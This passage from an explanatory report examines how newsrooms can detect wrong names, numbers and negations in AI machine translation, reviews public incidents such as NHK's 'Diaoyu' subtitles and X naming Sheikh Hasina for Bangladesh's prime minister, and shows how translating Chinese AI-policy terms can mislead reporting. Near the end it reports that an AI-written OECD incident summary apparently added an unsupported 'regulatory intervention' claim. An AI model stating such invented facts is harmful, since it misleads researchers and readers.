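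Some false alarms come from legitimate changes, such as "a dozen" for 12 or a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The software can allow for many of these because the rules are known, but it can't check whether each figure describes the right thing. Google Translate's version of the Chinese company report, which dropped the words "net profit", would pass because every figure was there.

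### Translating back

In back-translation, an AI translator turns the English version back into Polish, and software compares the result with the original. If "European Central Bank" is a mistake in the English, it comes back as *Europejski Bank Centralny*, which doesn't match the name in the original. The comparison should cover only names, figures and negation, because the wording will differ even when the translation is right. The second translator must not have access to the original, or it could copy it.

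Translating back also lets people see errors in a language they can't read. Specia's guidelines present their faulty translations this way, so an English reader can see that one turned Sundar Pichai into "Beautiful Pichai".

Translating the English back into the original language won't reveal every error. If the English version calls the Taiwanese politician 謝長廷 "Xie Changting", the name translates back into Chinese correctly, although he spells his surname Hsieh. When a Dutch article uses "Den Haag" to mean the Dutch government, "The Hague" also translates back correctly, although it can make English readers think of the international courts.

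Translating the text back into Polish adds new errors. If each translation has errors in 1% of sentences, about half of the mismatches come from the second translation, so precision would be about 50% at best, even if the software compared the two Polish texts perfectly.

### Asking both texts the same questions

A language model writes questions about the source, such as "Who offered the loan?", "Has Brussels approved it?" and "Who said so?" It answers each one twice, once from the source alone and once from the translation alone. The software flags any question whose answers differ or that can be answered from only one of the texts. To find content that the translation added, the model also has to write questions about the translation.

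This check can catch errors in who did what, which name matching can't. For example, a translation of one Pali verse has Māra's daughters tie up their father instead of the Buddha. The names might be the same in the original and the translation, but the answer to "Who will be tied up?" is different.

The check misses anything the model's questions don't cover. It also requires determining whether two answers in different languages mean the same thing, so the problem of matching names remains. A lenient comparison might accept "the Belgian government" for "Brussels".

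Dale and colleagues tested a related method in their study of hallucinations and omissions, using a model to check whether the source and translation each follow from the other. The method worked well for languages with plentiful training data but was near chance for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Current language models handle those languages better than the 2023 model did, but a question check would probably be weakest for them too.

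The table shows which of the five faults in the port-loan sentence each check should catch if the lookup finds the right entries and the second translation is accurate.

| Fault in the translation | Names | Numbers and dates | Translating back | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank for European Investment Bank | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Belgian government for Brussels | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a strict comparison |
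| €400 million for €40 million | No | Yes | Yes | If the model asks about the amount |
| "Has approved" for "has not approved" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keller's statement left out | Yes | Yes, because "Tuesday" is missing | Yes | Yes |

### Comparing several translators

Software can translate the article with two or three AI translators and flag the places where their names, figures or negations differ. This needs no database of names, so it can also check the names of people who aren't in one. It produces false alarms when the translators use different accepted spellings of a name, such as Mohammed and Muhammad.

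Agreement between AI translators doesn't prove that a name is right, because different systems learn from much of the same text. For example, if three translators all translate *The Catcher in the Rye* word for word into Italian, they will agree on the wrong title.

A cheaper version asks one translator for several versions. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this in their 2022 search for hallucinations in German-to-English translations. They produced ten more translations of each sentence, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how similar these were on average to the original translation:

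$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sim}(h_i, y)$$

Here *y* is the original translation, *h<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *N* new ones, and a low average flags a possible error. The method found a good share of the hallucinations but did much worse on smaller errors. The translator rarely makes up the same detail twice, such as a hotel, but it seems to repeat a wrong name. A check on names should therefore use a different developer's system.

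### Using the translator's own probability

This check costs almost nothing, because the translator already has a probability for each token it wrote. The software averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the first token and *L* is the number of tokens in the translation. It flags the sentences with the lowest averages. Guerreiro and colleagues set the limit at roughly the lowest 0.4%, which came to about 5,000 of their 1.3 million translations. They found that 10,000 clean translations were enough to set almost the same limit.

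In a sample of 200 flagged sentences, 33% had been translated correctly and about 67% contained an error of some kind. In one error the study found, a sentence about mobile phones that can do everything but laundry and vacuuming had been translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The researchers then had the translator produce ten alternatives for each of the 200 sentences and chose the best using COMET-QE, which scores quality without a reference translation. The share of correct translations rose to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to a third of what it had been.

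An average probability, however, hides a single doubtful name. Suppose the translator gives 21 tokens a probability of 0.9 and one token, in a bank's name, a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.86, only slightly below the 0.90 it would be if every token had 0.9. Checking the lowest probability within each name would catch more of these names, but it would also flag correct names that have several possible spellings.

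The study's best detector of name errors was a model trained to spot replaced words, but the vast majority of the translations it flagged were correct. Even the professional translators agreed only moderately on which names were wrong (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more on which translations were unrelated to the source (0.89).

Dale and colleagues found that the translator's probability was also the steadiest detector of hallucinations across their 18 translation directions. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a worse translation below a better one, where 0.5 is chance. The best detectors reached 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for the others. For omissions, the best method measured how much each source word contributed to the translation, since a word that contributed little may be missing. Both methods need access to the translator's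 internal numbers, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Changing one word in the source

Software engineers often test programs by making a small change to the input and checking that the output changes only where it should. To test a translation this way, software replaces "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" in the Polish sentence, translates both versions and compares them. If the bank or the amount also changes, the translator did not translate that detail consistently, and the software flags the sentence.

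The software needs to turn off random variation first, or two translations of the same sentence could differ. Some differences are legitimate. If the software replaces a man's name with a woman's, other words may have to change gender in many languages. The check's biggest weakness is that it only finds errors that differ between translations. If the translator wrongly writes "European Central Bank" both times, the check finds nothing. Since translators tend to repeat wrong names, this check probably misses many of them.

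The software can also change the name itself, for example by putting a different bank into the Polish sentence. If the English doesn't change, the translator is filling in the name from memory. This would be a good way to look for cases where the translator replaces an obscure official with a famous one.

### Using a language model as judge

A language model can read the source and the translation together and list the errors it finds. The list is most useful to an editor if the model quotes the wrong words beside the source words and explains the difference.

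In WMT's 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues compared automatic checkers' lists of translation errors, character by character, with the errors one human annotator had marked. A second annotator's marks show how closely another person could match the first.

| Who or what marked the errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 47.0% | 48.3% |
| GemSpanEval (a fine-tuned Gemma model) | 27.7% | 10.9% |
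| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| AIP (OpenAI reasoning models with a prompt) | 9.8% | 20.2% |

The human figures are averages over 14 language pairs, and the others are averages over 16. Scoring by character is strict. Prompted models did far better in the English-to-Russian test by Popov and colleagues, which counted any overlap as a match.

Detectors trained for a particular kind of text often fail on others. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared several detectors of unsupported content on six kinds of task, including 479 translations. GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt was best at marking unsupported words in translations, with an F1 of 0.435. The detector with the highest overall score reached 0.865 on question answering, which its developers had trained it for, but only 0.398 on translation. The translations came from older neural translators, whose errors are probably easier to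 spot than those of current models.

A judge can also give only a score, which is cheaper. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had GPT-5.4 score up to 20 segments at a time without listing or explaining errors. The software then has to flag segments that score below a threshold, which is hard to choose. Even if two judges rank translations equally well, a small change in the threshold can affect their results very differently. Garland and Berger couldn't know whether a threshold that suited the 2025 data would suit the 2026 data, so they chose a system whose results changed little over a range of thresholds. A newsroom can avoid much of this problem by setting the threshold using its own checked articles. But if a low score comes without a reason, the editor has to reread the whole segment.

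### Having the model correct itself

In the self-correction variant, the same model translates, scores its translation and revises it. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built for the contest on difficult names. GPT-4o received the correct name and a short description from Wikidata, then translated the question. It scored its translation out of five for the name and five for the rest, and revised it if the total was below ten. It could do this twice, and each round took two more calls to the model.

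Most of the improvement came from supplying the names, which raised the combined score for names and overall quality from 33–62 to 85–94, depending on the language. Self-correction then added between 0.19 points (Spanish) and 1.66 points (Turkish).

Having the model give feedback on its own translation did fix cases in which it had ignored the name it was given. The established Korean title of the song "White Army, Black Baron" means "The Red Army Is the Strongest". GPT-4o first translated the English title literally, although the Korean title was in its prompt, then corrected the mistake after its own feedback identified it. The feedback could do this only because the prompt contained the right name. Without that name, the model has the same gaps in knowledge when it reviews the translation as when it wrote it.

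Automatic correction without supplied names can also make translations worse. In the 2025 WMT contest, only two of the six entries that corrected other systems' translations clearly improved the average COMET score. An entry that told its model only to correct errors lowered the score slightly. COMET is a poor measure of whether names are right, so these results are better evidence about general quality than about facts.

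### The critical-error task and its successors

In 2021, WMT ran a task, using Specia's guidelines, in which software had to classify each translated sentence as containing a critical error or not. Critical errors were changes in any of five categories: hateful, violent or profane content; health or safety risks; names; negation or sentiment; and numbers, dates or units.

The category for names covers names that the translator deleted, replaced, garbled, wrongly left untranslated or added. In one example, "They are the worst band!" becomes "Cold Play are the worst band!" In another, the emphatic "IS" in a sentence about Wikipedia becomes "Islamic State".

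The yes-or-no answer covers all five kinds of error together, so a system could do well overall and still miss most wrong names. The texts were also unlike news. The guidelines say to expect many usernames, and the examples include complaints about edited web pages.

In one of WMT's two successor tasks for 2026, participants judge whether a segment is free of errors and could be published without further work. A segment counts as error-free if annotators marked nothing in it and scored it at least 85 out of 100. Faults of style and tone count as errors, so a system can correctly flag a segment that has no factual errors. In the other task, participants mark each error as major or minor, with major errors weighted four times as heavily, and report omissions separately. They can also name the type of error, but this doesn't affect their score. Neither task therefore measures how well software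 finds wrong names.

The organisers subtitled their October 2026 findings "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3*. This helps newsrooms that can't send unpublished articles to another company, because they can run such models themselves.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious errors are rare in ordinary news, so even a good check raises mostly false alarms. If *p* is the share of sentences that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good sentences that the check wrongly flags, then

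$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1% of sentences are wrong, and a check flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 sentences, 100 are wrong and the check flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged sentences, or about 15%, are wrong.

Recall is 90% throughout the table, and the other two figures vary. At the error rate in the 0.17% row, one article in 20 would contain an error.

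| Sentences that are wrong | Precision if the check flags 5% of good sentences | Flags 1% | Flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.17% | 3% | 13% | 60% |

So a precision figure from a test full of errors doesn't apply to a newspaper. The 67% precision for low-probability sentences, for example, came from the worst 0.4% of a large collection. Precision falls further as AI translators improve, because the same check produces almost as many false alarms while there are fewer errors to find.

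Simple accuracy is misleading too. The check in the example gives the right answer for 95% of sentences, but software that never raised an alarm would be right for 99%. For its error-free task, WMT therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. With *TP* and *FP* for true and false alarms, *FN* for missed errors and *TN* for good sentences that the check leaves alone, it is

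$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The check in the example scores 0.36, and software that never raises an alarm gets 0.

### What the alarms cost an editor

A check with 15% precision can still be useful. Suppose a newsroom translates 50 articles a day, each 30 sentences long, and 15 of the 1,500 sentences are wrong. The check raises about 88 alarms, of which 13 or 14 are real errors. If each alarm takes a minute to settle, that is about an hour and a half of work. Comparing every sentence with its source at the same speed would take 25 hours.

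The newsroom couldn't use such a check to hold back articles automatically, because about 78% of correct 30-sentence articles would trigger at least one false alarm. The editor also has to review each alarm carefully, even though about six in seven are false. If a tired editor dismisses a third of the real alarms, the share of errors fixed falls from 90% to 60%.

The estimate of one minute per alarm assumes the editor reads the source language. If nobody on duty reads Polish, an editor can still quickly resolve an alarm that shows "European Investment Bank" beside "European Central Bank", but a quality score of 71 is almost useless.

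### Which checks to combine

Combining checks can raise recall or precision, but usually not both. If two checks like the one in the example make independent mistakes, alerting the editor only when both flag a sentence raises precision from 15% to 77% and lowers recall to 81%. Alerting the editor when either check flags a sentence raises recall to 99% and lowers precision to 9%.

In practice, checks aren't independent. Guerreiro and colleagues found that several methods usually flagged the same hallucinations, but most smaller errors were flagged by only one. Requiring methods to agree would therefore keep the warnings about hallucinations, such as invented hotels, but lose many about wrong names. It can also lose hallucinations, as when the team kept only the low-probability sentences that also had a poor COMET-QE score and lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that probability alone had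 found.

Alerting the editor to everything creates the opposite problem of too many alerts. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) ran three detectors on 1,485 translations from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, into English by a small version of NLLB-200. At least one detector flagged 481 of them, but all three agreed on only 6. Nobody checked which alarms were right. The detector built for the study sometimes flagged harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and subjects that the Sinhala sentence leaves out but English grammar requires. Flagging added subjects would constantly cause false alarms in Japanese or Chinese news, where sentences also often omit them.

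The evidence therefore favours using each check for different errors instead of taking a vote. Comparing names and numbers suits every article, because these checks cover facts that general scores miss and their alarms are quick to settle. A language model from a different developer than the translator's should then read the whole article beside its source, with the database names supplied. It can look for lost negations, changed roles and missing clauses, which the comparisons can't detect. If the newsroom has access to the translator's probabilities, the lowest-scoring sentences are worth an extra look, especially for languages with little training data. No study has tested this combination on published news, so a newsroom should first run it on a few hundred articles that a bilingual editor has already checked.

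Some errors would still get past all of these checks, such as "Xie" where the name should be "Hsieh", or a mention of "The Hague" that readers take to mean a court. A list of names and explanations written by an editor who knows the country would probably help more with these errors than another detector.

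## What has happened when such errors reached the public?

On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, shut down its automatic subtitles in every language because some of the Chinese subtitles had called the Senkaku Islands by their Chinese name, Diaoyu. Japan controls the islands, and China also claims them. The subtitles appeared on NHK's English-language international channel during a report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States.

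The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures, includes *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), from the Yomiuri newspaper. The article quotes two subtitles: "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". An NHK employee noticed them, and NHK ended the translation service the same day. Two days later its president, Nobuo Inaba, announced that "unstable translations" had made the service unsuitable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

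According to *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a Jiji news agency report in the same database, NHK made English captions from the programme's audio and Google's AI translated them in real time, leaving editors no time to check the subtitles before viewers saw them.

Yomiuri counts nine languages and Jiji ten, perhaps because Chinese has two scripts. Viewers who used subtitles in the other languages, including Ukrainian, lost them too. NHK had added Ukrainian subtitles on 2 March 2022, about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion (ABU, *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles*, 2022).

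### Two names for the same islands

It is debatable whether the subtitles were mistranslated. Senkaku and Diaoyu are names for the same islands, so the subtitles didn't replace one place with another. Diaoyu is also the usual name in Chinese, which makes it a reasonable choice for an AI translator trained on Chinese text, especially in a story about the Chinese government's views. A Chinese-language newspaper outside Japan could print "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands" without anyone calling it an error.

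The choice of name matters to NHK because each name implies a territorial claim. A Japanese public broadcaster that writes "Diaoyu" appears to side with China. Neither government would write "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which combines China's name for the islands with the name of the Japanese prefecture that administers them.

Most of the usual tests would miss this error. An expert using MQM would probably classify it as a terminology error rather than an accuracy error, because the translation ignores a term that the broadcaster requires. Software that matches names through Wikidata would find the same entry for both names and not flag an error. M-ETA would count "Diaoyu" as correct if native speakers had listed it as an accepted name, which they probably would have. Checking the translation against a list of the names that NHK requires would catch the error.

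NHK also had a recent reason to be sensitive about this name. On 19 August 2024, a Chinese contractor who translated scripts and read the news on NHK's international radio service went off script for about 20 seconds. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he called the islands Chinese territory. NHK ended his contract two days later, and Inaba apologised at a meeting of the governing party.

The Asia Business Daily's *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error* reports that the director of international broadcasting then resigned, four top executives gave back half a month's salary, and NHK disciplined five other people. The error in the 2025 subtitles was much milder, since they contained no claim about ownership beyond the name itself. Without the earlier scandal, NHK might have corrected the name and kept the subtitles.

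### A minister and the wrong prime minister

The clearest public case of an AI translator naming the wrong person happened on the social media platform X. On 28 October 2026, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted in Japanese that he had met Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh. X's automatic English translation instead named Sheikh Hasina, who lost power in an uprising in 2024 and lives in exile in India.

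*Lost in translation?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times, describes two similar errors. After Akazawa met online with Kuwait's oil minister, Tareq Al-Roumi, the English version of his post named Qatar's energy minister instead. The translation of a post about Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also gave a wrong name. The Kuwaiti meeting was on 5 November, so X was still changing names more than a week after the first error.

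Japanese minister Akazawa blamed X's translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique, and told reporters that Bangladeshis might think he didn't know who their prime minister was. bdnews24.com's *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026) quotes a post in which he complained of "widespread confusion overseas" and wanted a "fundamental review" of the platform. X did not immediately respond to AFP.

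The error fits the pattern of a model replacing a name with one it learned in training. Hasina had been prime minister for 15 years when she fell from power, so her name would have appeared beside that title in the training data far more often than Rahman's. The Qatari minister's name may have replaced the Kuwaiti minister's for the same reason, though this is a guess without an explanation from X. The three errors can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the names in Akazawa's posts that X translated correctly.

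Akazawa had attached photographs of himself with Rahman, so people who knew Bangladeshi politics could see that something was wrong. Other readers saw a fluent English sentence and might not have recognised Rahman in the photographs. The translation appeared under the minister's name, so readers would naturally blame him for the error, and a foreign reporter who relied on it could have named the wrong prime minister.

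More people now see such translations without asking for them. X extended automatic translation to a much wider range of posts earlier in 2026, according to *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

There seems to be no equally well-documented case of an AI translator putting the wrong person or organisation into a newspaper article. Given the error rates in tests, such errors have probably happened, but either nobody noticed them or newspapers corrected them quietly.

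### Subtitles that swore

In April 2026, South Korea's public broadcaster, KBS, streamed the launch of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, on YouTube with live AI subtitles. The software turned technical terms into Korean profanity, an error any Korean viewer could notice. KBS apologised and promised better filtering.

These details come from *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry's AI-written summary gives neither the English terms nor the Korean ones, so the cause is unclear. A filter for offensive words should prevent a repeat, but it would not catch errors such as naming the wrong prime minister.

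### GCtranslate in the Canadian government

Canadian federal employees use an AI translator called GCtranslate for English and French. It isn't a newsroom tool, but the government has published a good deal about how people should check its output.

The federal Translation Bureau built GCtranslate and trained it on the bureau's own translations. Public Services and Procurement Canada launched it internally in June 2025. About 800 people a day used it there to translate around a million words, and more than 90% of users were satisfied, according to the department's *GCTranslate presentation*. By June 2026 it had translated over 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The rest of the government is due to get it between 30 April 2026 and March 2027.

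Translators at the bureau assess the quality of the results, but the employee who uses the tool is responsible for the text. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warns staff that the tool may make errors and says careful review is essential. It also reminds them that they must still comply with the Official Languages Act, which gives English and French equal status in federal institutions. The bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* advises considering the consequences an error could have before using any AI translator.

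In November 2026, the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup reported in *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. Those six months probably began with the government-wide launch, since the tool is older than that.

A tool with this many users will make many errors even if it is good, so a report of many errors doesn't show that the tool is bad. One serious error in every 10,000 words would add up to 30,000 errors in 300 million words. The 90% satisfaction rate doesn't show that the tool is accurate either, because an employee who reads little French can be satisfied with a fluent mistranslation.

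The bureau will also have fewer people to check translations. Morrison (2026), in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*, reports that the bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign. Elizabeth Marshman, a translation scholar quoted in Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, was impressed by the number of pages the tool produces but said the number "does not guarantee effective communication" unless skilled people monitor the output.

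### How people found the errors

Human interpreters also make errors in public that go unnoticed. After a summit in New Delhi on 2 July 2026, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called his Japanese counterpart, Sanae Takaichi, "My sister, Prime Minister Takaichi" in Hindi. The interpreter translated this as "beautiful sister", and Takaichi repeated the compliment to the press. Hiru News' *'Lost in translation' moment catches attention at India-Japan talks* (2026) reports that the Japanese government explained the mistake five days later.

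| Error | Who raised or explained it publicly | Time until then | Could the audience notice without the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diaoyu" in NHK's Chinese subtitles | NHK, after an employee noticed | 2 days | Yes, if they knew which name NHK uses |
| Hasina for Rahman on X | The minister who wrote the post | About 8 days | Only if they recognised Rahman or knew that Hasina had left office |
| Profanity in KBS's subtitles | KBS | Not recorded | Yes |
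| "Beautiful sister" at the summit | The Japanese government | 5 days | No |

Every error in the table involved a government or a national broadcaster, which could call a press conference or publish a correction that journalists would report. The two errors about people also concerned events that many people had witnessed. Hindi speakers had heard Modi, and Rahman was in the photographs. By contrast, few people could have corrected a wrong name for a port authority's spokeswoman, and she might never have seen the translation.

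### Who checks translated news and what readers are told

Newsrooms have much less time to check live subtitles than written articles. At both NHK and KBS, the errors were on screen before anyone could stop them. An editor can compare an article with its source before publication, but readers may not be able to tell whether one has.

The South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shimbun* tells readers when it has used an AI translator. An English article by Choi (2026), *Japan's first U.S. investment 'Project No. 1' fails to secure bilateral agreement*, carries the notice "This article was translated by an AI tool" and a link for feedback. The notice doesn't indicate whether a person checked the English against the Korean. Since the reporter's byline appears above the translation, readers could blame her for the software's errors, much as they could blame Akazawa for X's errors.

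The same page has an automatic summary, with a Korean notice recommending that people read it together with the full article. Readers can check a summary that way, but someone who reads only English can't check a translation against the Korean original. Most useful feedback through the feedback link would have to come from bilingual readers, because in the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors in translations from Spanish. A notice that linked to the Korean original and named the editor who had checked the English would be more helpful to people who read only English.

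Correcting a translation can also be difficult. A newspaper can add a note to a translated article on its own website, but a live subtitle has already disappeared. Akazawa had written the correct name on X and could only complain about the English translation. When a newspaper corrects the original article, it must also correct every translation, or the error will remain in the other languages.

There is little documentation of how newsrooms' corrections policies deal with translation errors. No newsroom appears to have published an audit of the accuracy of its machine-translated articles, or a count of the corrections that translation errors caused. Meanwhile, Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that more and more organisations are considering removing people from the translation process altogether.

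### Why incidents can't give an error rate

These cases show that fluent wrong names do reach the public, and what they can cost. They can't show how often it happens, because an error enters the record only if someone notices it and tells the public. The expected number of recorded cases is

$$C = N \times e \times d \times r$$

where *N* is the number of translated articles, *e* the share with a serious error, *d* the chance that someone notices an error, and *r* the chance that a noticed error becomes public. Suppose there are 10 million articles and ten recorded cases. That fits an error rate of 1% if one error in 10,000 becomes public, and an error rate of 10% if one in 100,000 does. Nobody knows *d* or *r*, so the count of cases can't decide between the two.

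Colliander reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. His Swedish headline gives the figure as "en biljon", which looks like "a billion" but means a trillion, so a translator who wrote "a billion" would make the number a thousand times too small. Most of the words Google Translate handles are not news, but the few known cases are a tiny sample of whatever errors they contain.

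The sample is also skewed toward errors that make good stories, such as swearing in a national broadcaster's live stream, a mistake about a disputed territory or one that embarrasses a minister, rather than a wrong figure in a report about a regional bank. Errors are also more likely to become public when many people read both languages.

*AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is a list of errors involving AI in journalism, kept for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Tobitt asks readers to send in any she has missed. Its opening examples involve fake authors and a made-up quotation. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of one author only when an invoice arrived under a different name. No similar clue appears after a translator changes a name, so such errors are less likely to reach a list like hers.

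Counting reports would also give a misleading total. The AI Incident Database groups three press reports under its one NHK incident. The stories about Akazawa in AFP, The Straits Times and bdnews24.com come largely from one source. The Straits Times took its story from AFP, and bdnews24.com took most of its own from The Straits Times, adding Akazawa's post.

Records of these errors can also be wrong. The OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error*, also written by AI, lists "regulatory intervention" as one result of the subtitles. The Yomiuri and Jiji reports mention no regulator and describe the shutdown as NHK's own decision. The claim may come from another article, or the software may have invented it. It reads as fluently as the rest of the entry, and a researcher counting regulatory responses in the OECD's monitor would include it.

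A rise in reported cases wouldn't show that AI translators are getting worse. X began translating many more posts automatically in 2026, so more errors could reach the public even if each translation were more accurate.

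## How could such errors distort reporting on AI policy?

Most countries first publish their AI laws, plans and speeches in their own language, and reporters abroad mostly read them in English. European Union laws are easier to follow because the EU publishes them in all 24 official languages. A French minister's speech, a Korean draft regulation or a Japanese company's announcement often has no official English version on the day it appears, so a foreign reporter has to use an AI translator or someone else's summary. Nearly all the recorded disputes over wording are about Chinese documents, probably because more analysts study them.

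### One phrase in China's Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities until 2030. One sentence about AI ends with the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The consultancy Trivium China translated this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

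The disputed term is 通用人工智能. 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", and Chinese writers use the full term both for AGI and for AI that can do many kinds of task, as chatbots already do. According to a footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the right English translation depends on the context.

| Translation | What it would lead a reader to believe |
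|---|---|
| China will explore development paths for **general-purpose AI** | Officials want better versions of tools that already exist |
| China will explore development paths for **artificial general intelligence** | Beijing has joined the race for human-level AI |

Both translations are fluent and defensible, so an expert using MQM might mark no error in either. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (Trivium China, 2026) explains that American policymakers are still arguing about China's intentions towards AGI, so the choice between the translations matters.

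Specialists disagree about the term too. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats it as AGI and points to local programmes that began in 2020. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University put the Chinese term first in their list of misconceptions about China's AGI work. GovAI quotes a state newspaper that defines the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity suggest something beyond a chatbot, but the definition doesn't mention matching human abilities.

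Trivium's analysts took the sentence as a reference to AGI but thought the verb "explore" was a cautious choice. A headline that replaced it with "build" would also mislead readers, whichever noun it used.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, explains that in English, safety is mainly about the harm a system might do to the world around it, and security about the harm attackers might do to the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. Because both words are usually translated as 安全, the old and new names can be identical in Chinese, so a Chinese reader could miss the change. Zhao proposes using a separate word, 安保, for security in technical writing, while leaving the names of existing laws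 and standards unchanged.

Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. One Chinese standard gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET explained in a translator's note that it preferred "safety" because the document mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems. Someone who saw only the first title might expect rules about hackers. The document also contains guidance on how chatbots should answer questions about China's political system, which a reader would not expect from either title.

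Careful translators render the Chinese word 安全 as "safety" or "security" depending on the context. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), an English report from China's state news agency, mentions "development and security", "the bottom line of security", AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and the "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0". The Chinese is almost certainly 安全 each time.

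Inconsistent translation can make a policy seem to have changed when it hasn't. In 2018 DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, translated a Chinese leadership phrase about AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in April 2025, DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* used "safe, reliable, and controllable". A reader who compared the two English versions could conclude that Xi had shifted his emphasis from security to safety. The editor added a note about the difference, which an AI translator normally wouldn't do.

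Even a correct English translation can mislead if the Chinese term covers different things. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on what its English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project (2025), objected that China's official standards also use *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, to refer to political control. Violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks in the standard he examined, and 10 of the 17 companies had helped draft such standards.

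Colville's evidence shows that the term includes censorship, but it doesn't show that the companies are unconcerned about catastrophic risks. Usage varies by document. A 2024 Chinese Communist Party decision proposed a system for overseeing AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, and an expert interviewed by China Media Project took the word to mean physical safety, not control of content. By contrast, Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security listed threats to the political regime among AI's six main risks.

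### Drafts, standards and duties

The standard on generative AI exists in four versions, and CSET has translated them under nearly the same title:

| Title of CSET's translation | What it is |
|---|---|
| *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) | Draft technical document |
| *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* | Final technical document, meant to inform a national standard |
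| *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* | Draft national standard |
| *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* | Final national standard |

An early draft of the technical document mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard did not. A reporter who confused the two could write that China's national standard covers these risks. None of the four is a law, although Colville notes that companies must meet the standards before they can legally launch a model.

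Sometimes only the draft is available. China finalised a related standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The phrase "draft law" can also mislead. The talk *AI Policy in China* describes two proposals for a Chinese AI law, both written by experts and neither a government bill. A translated headline about "China's draft AI law" would sound as if the legislature were about to vote.

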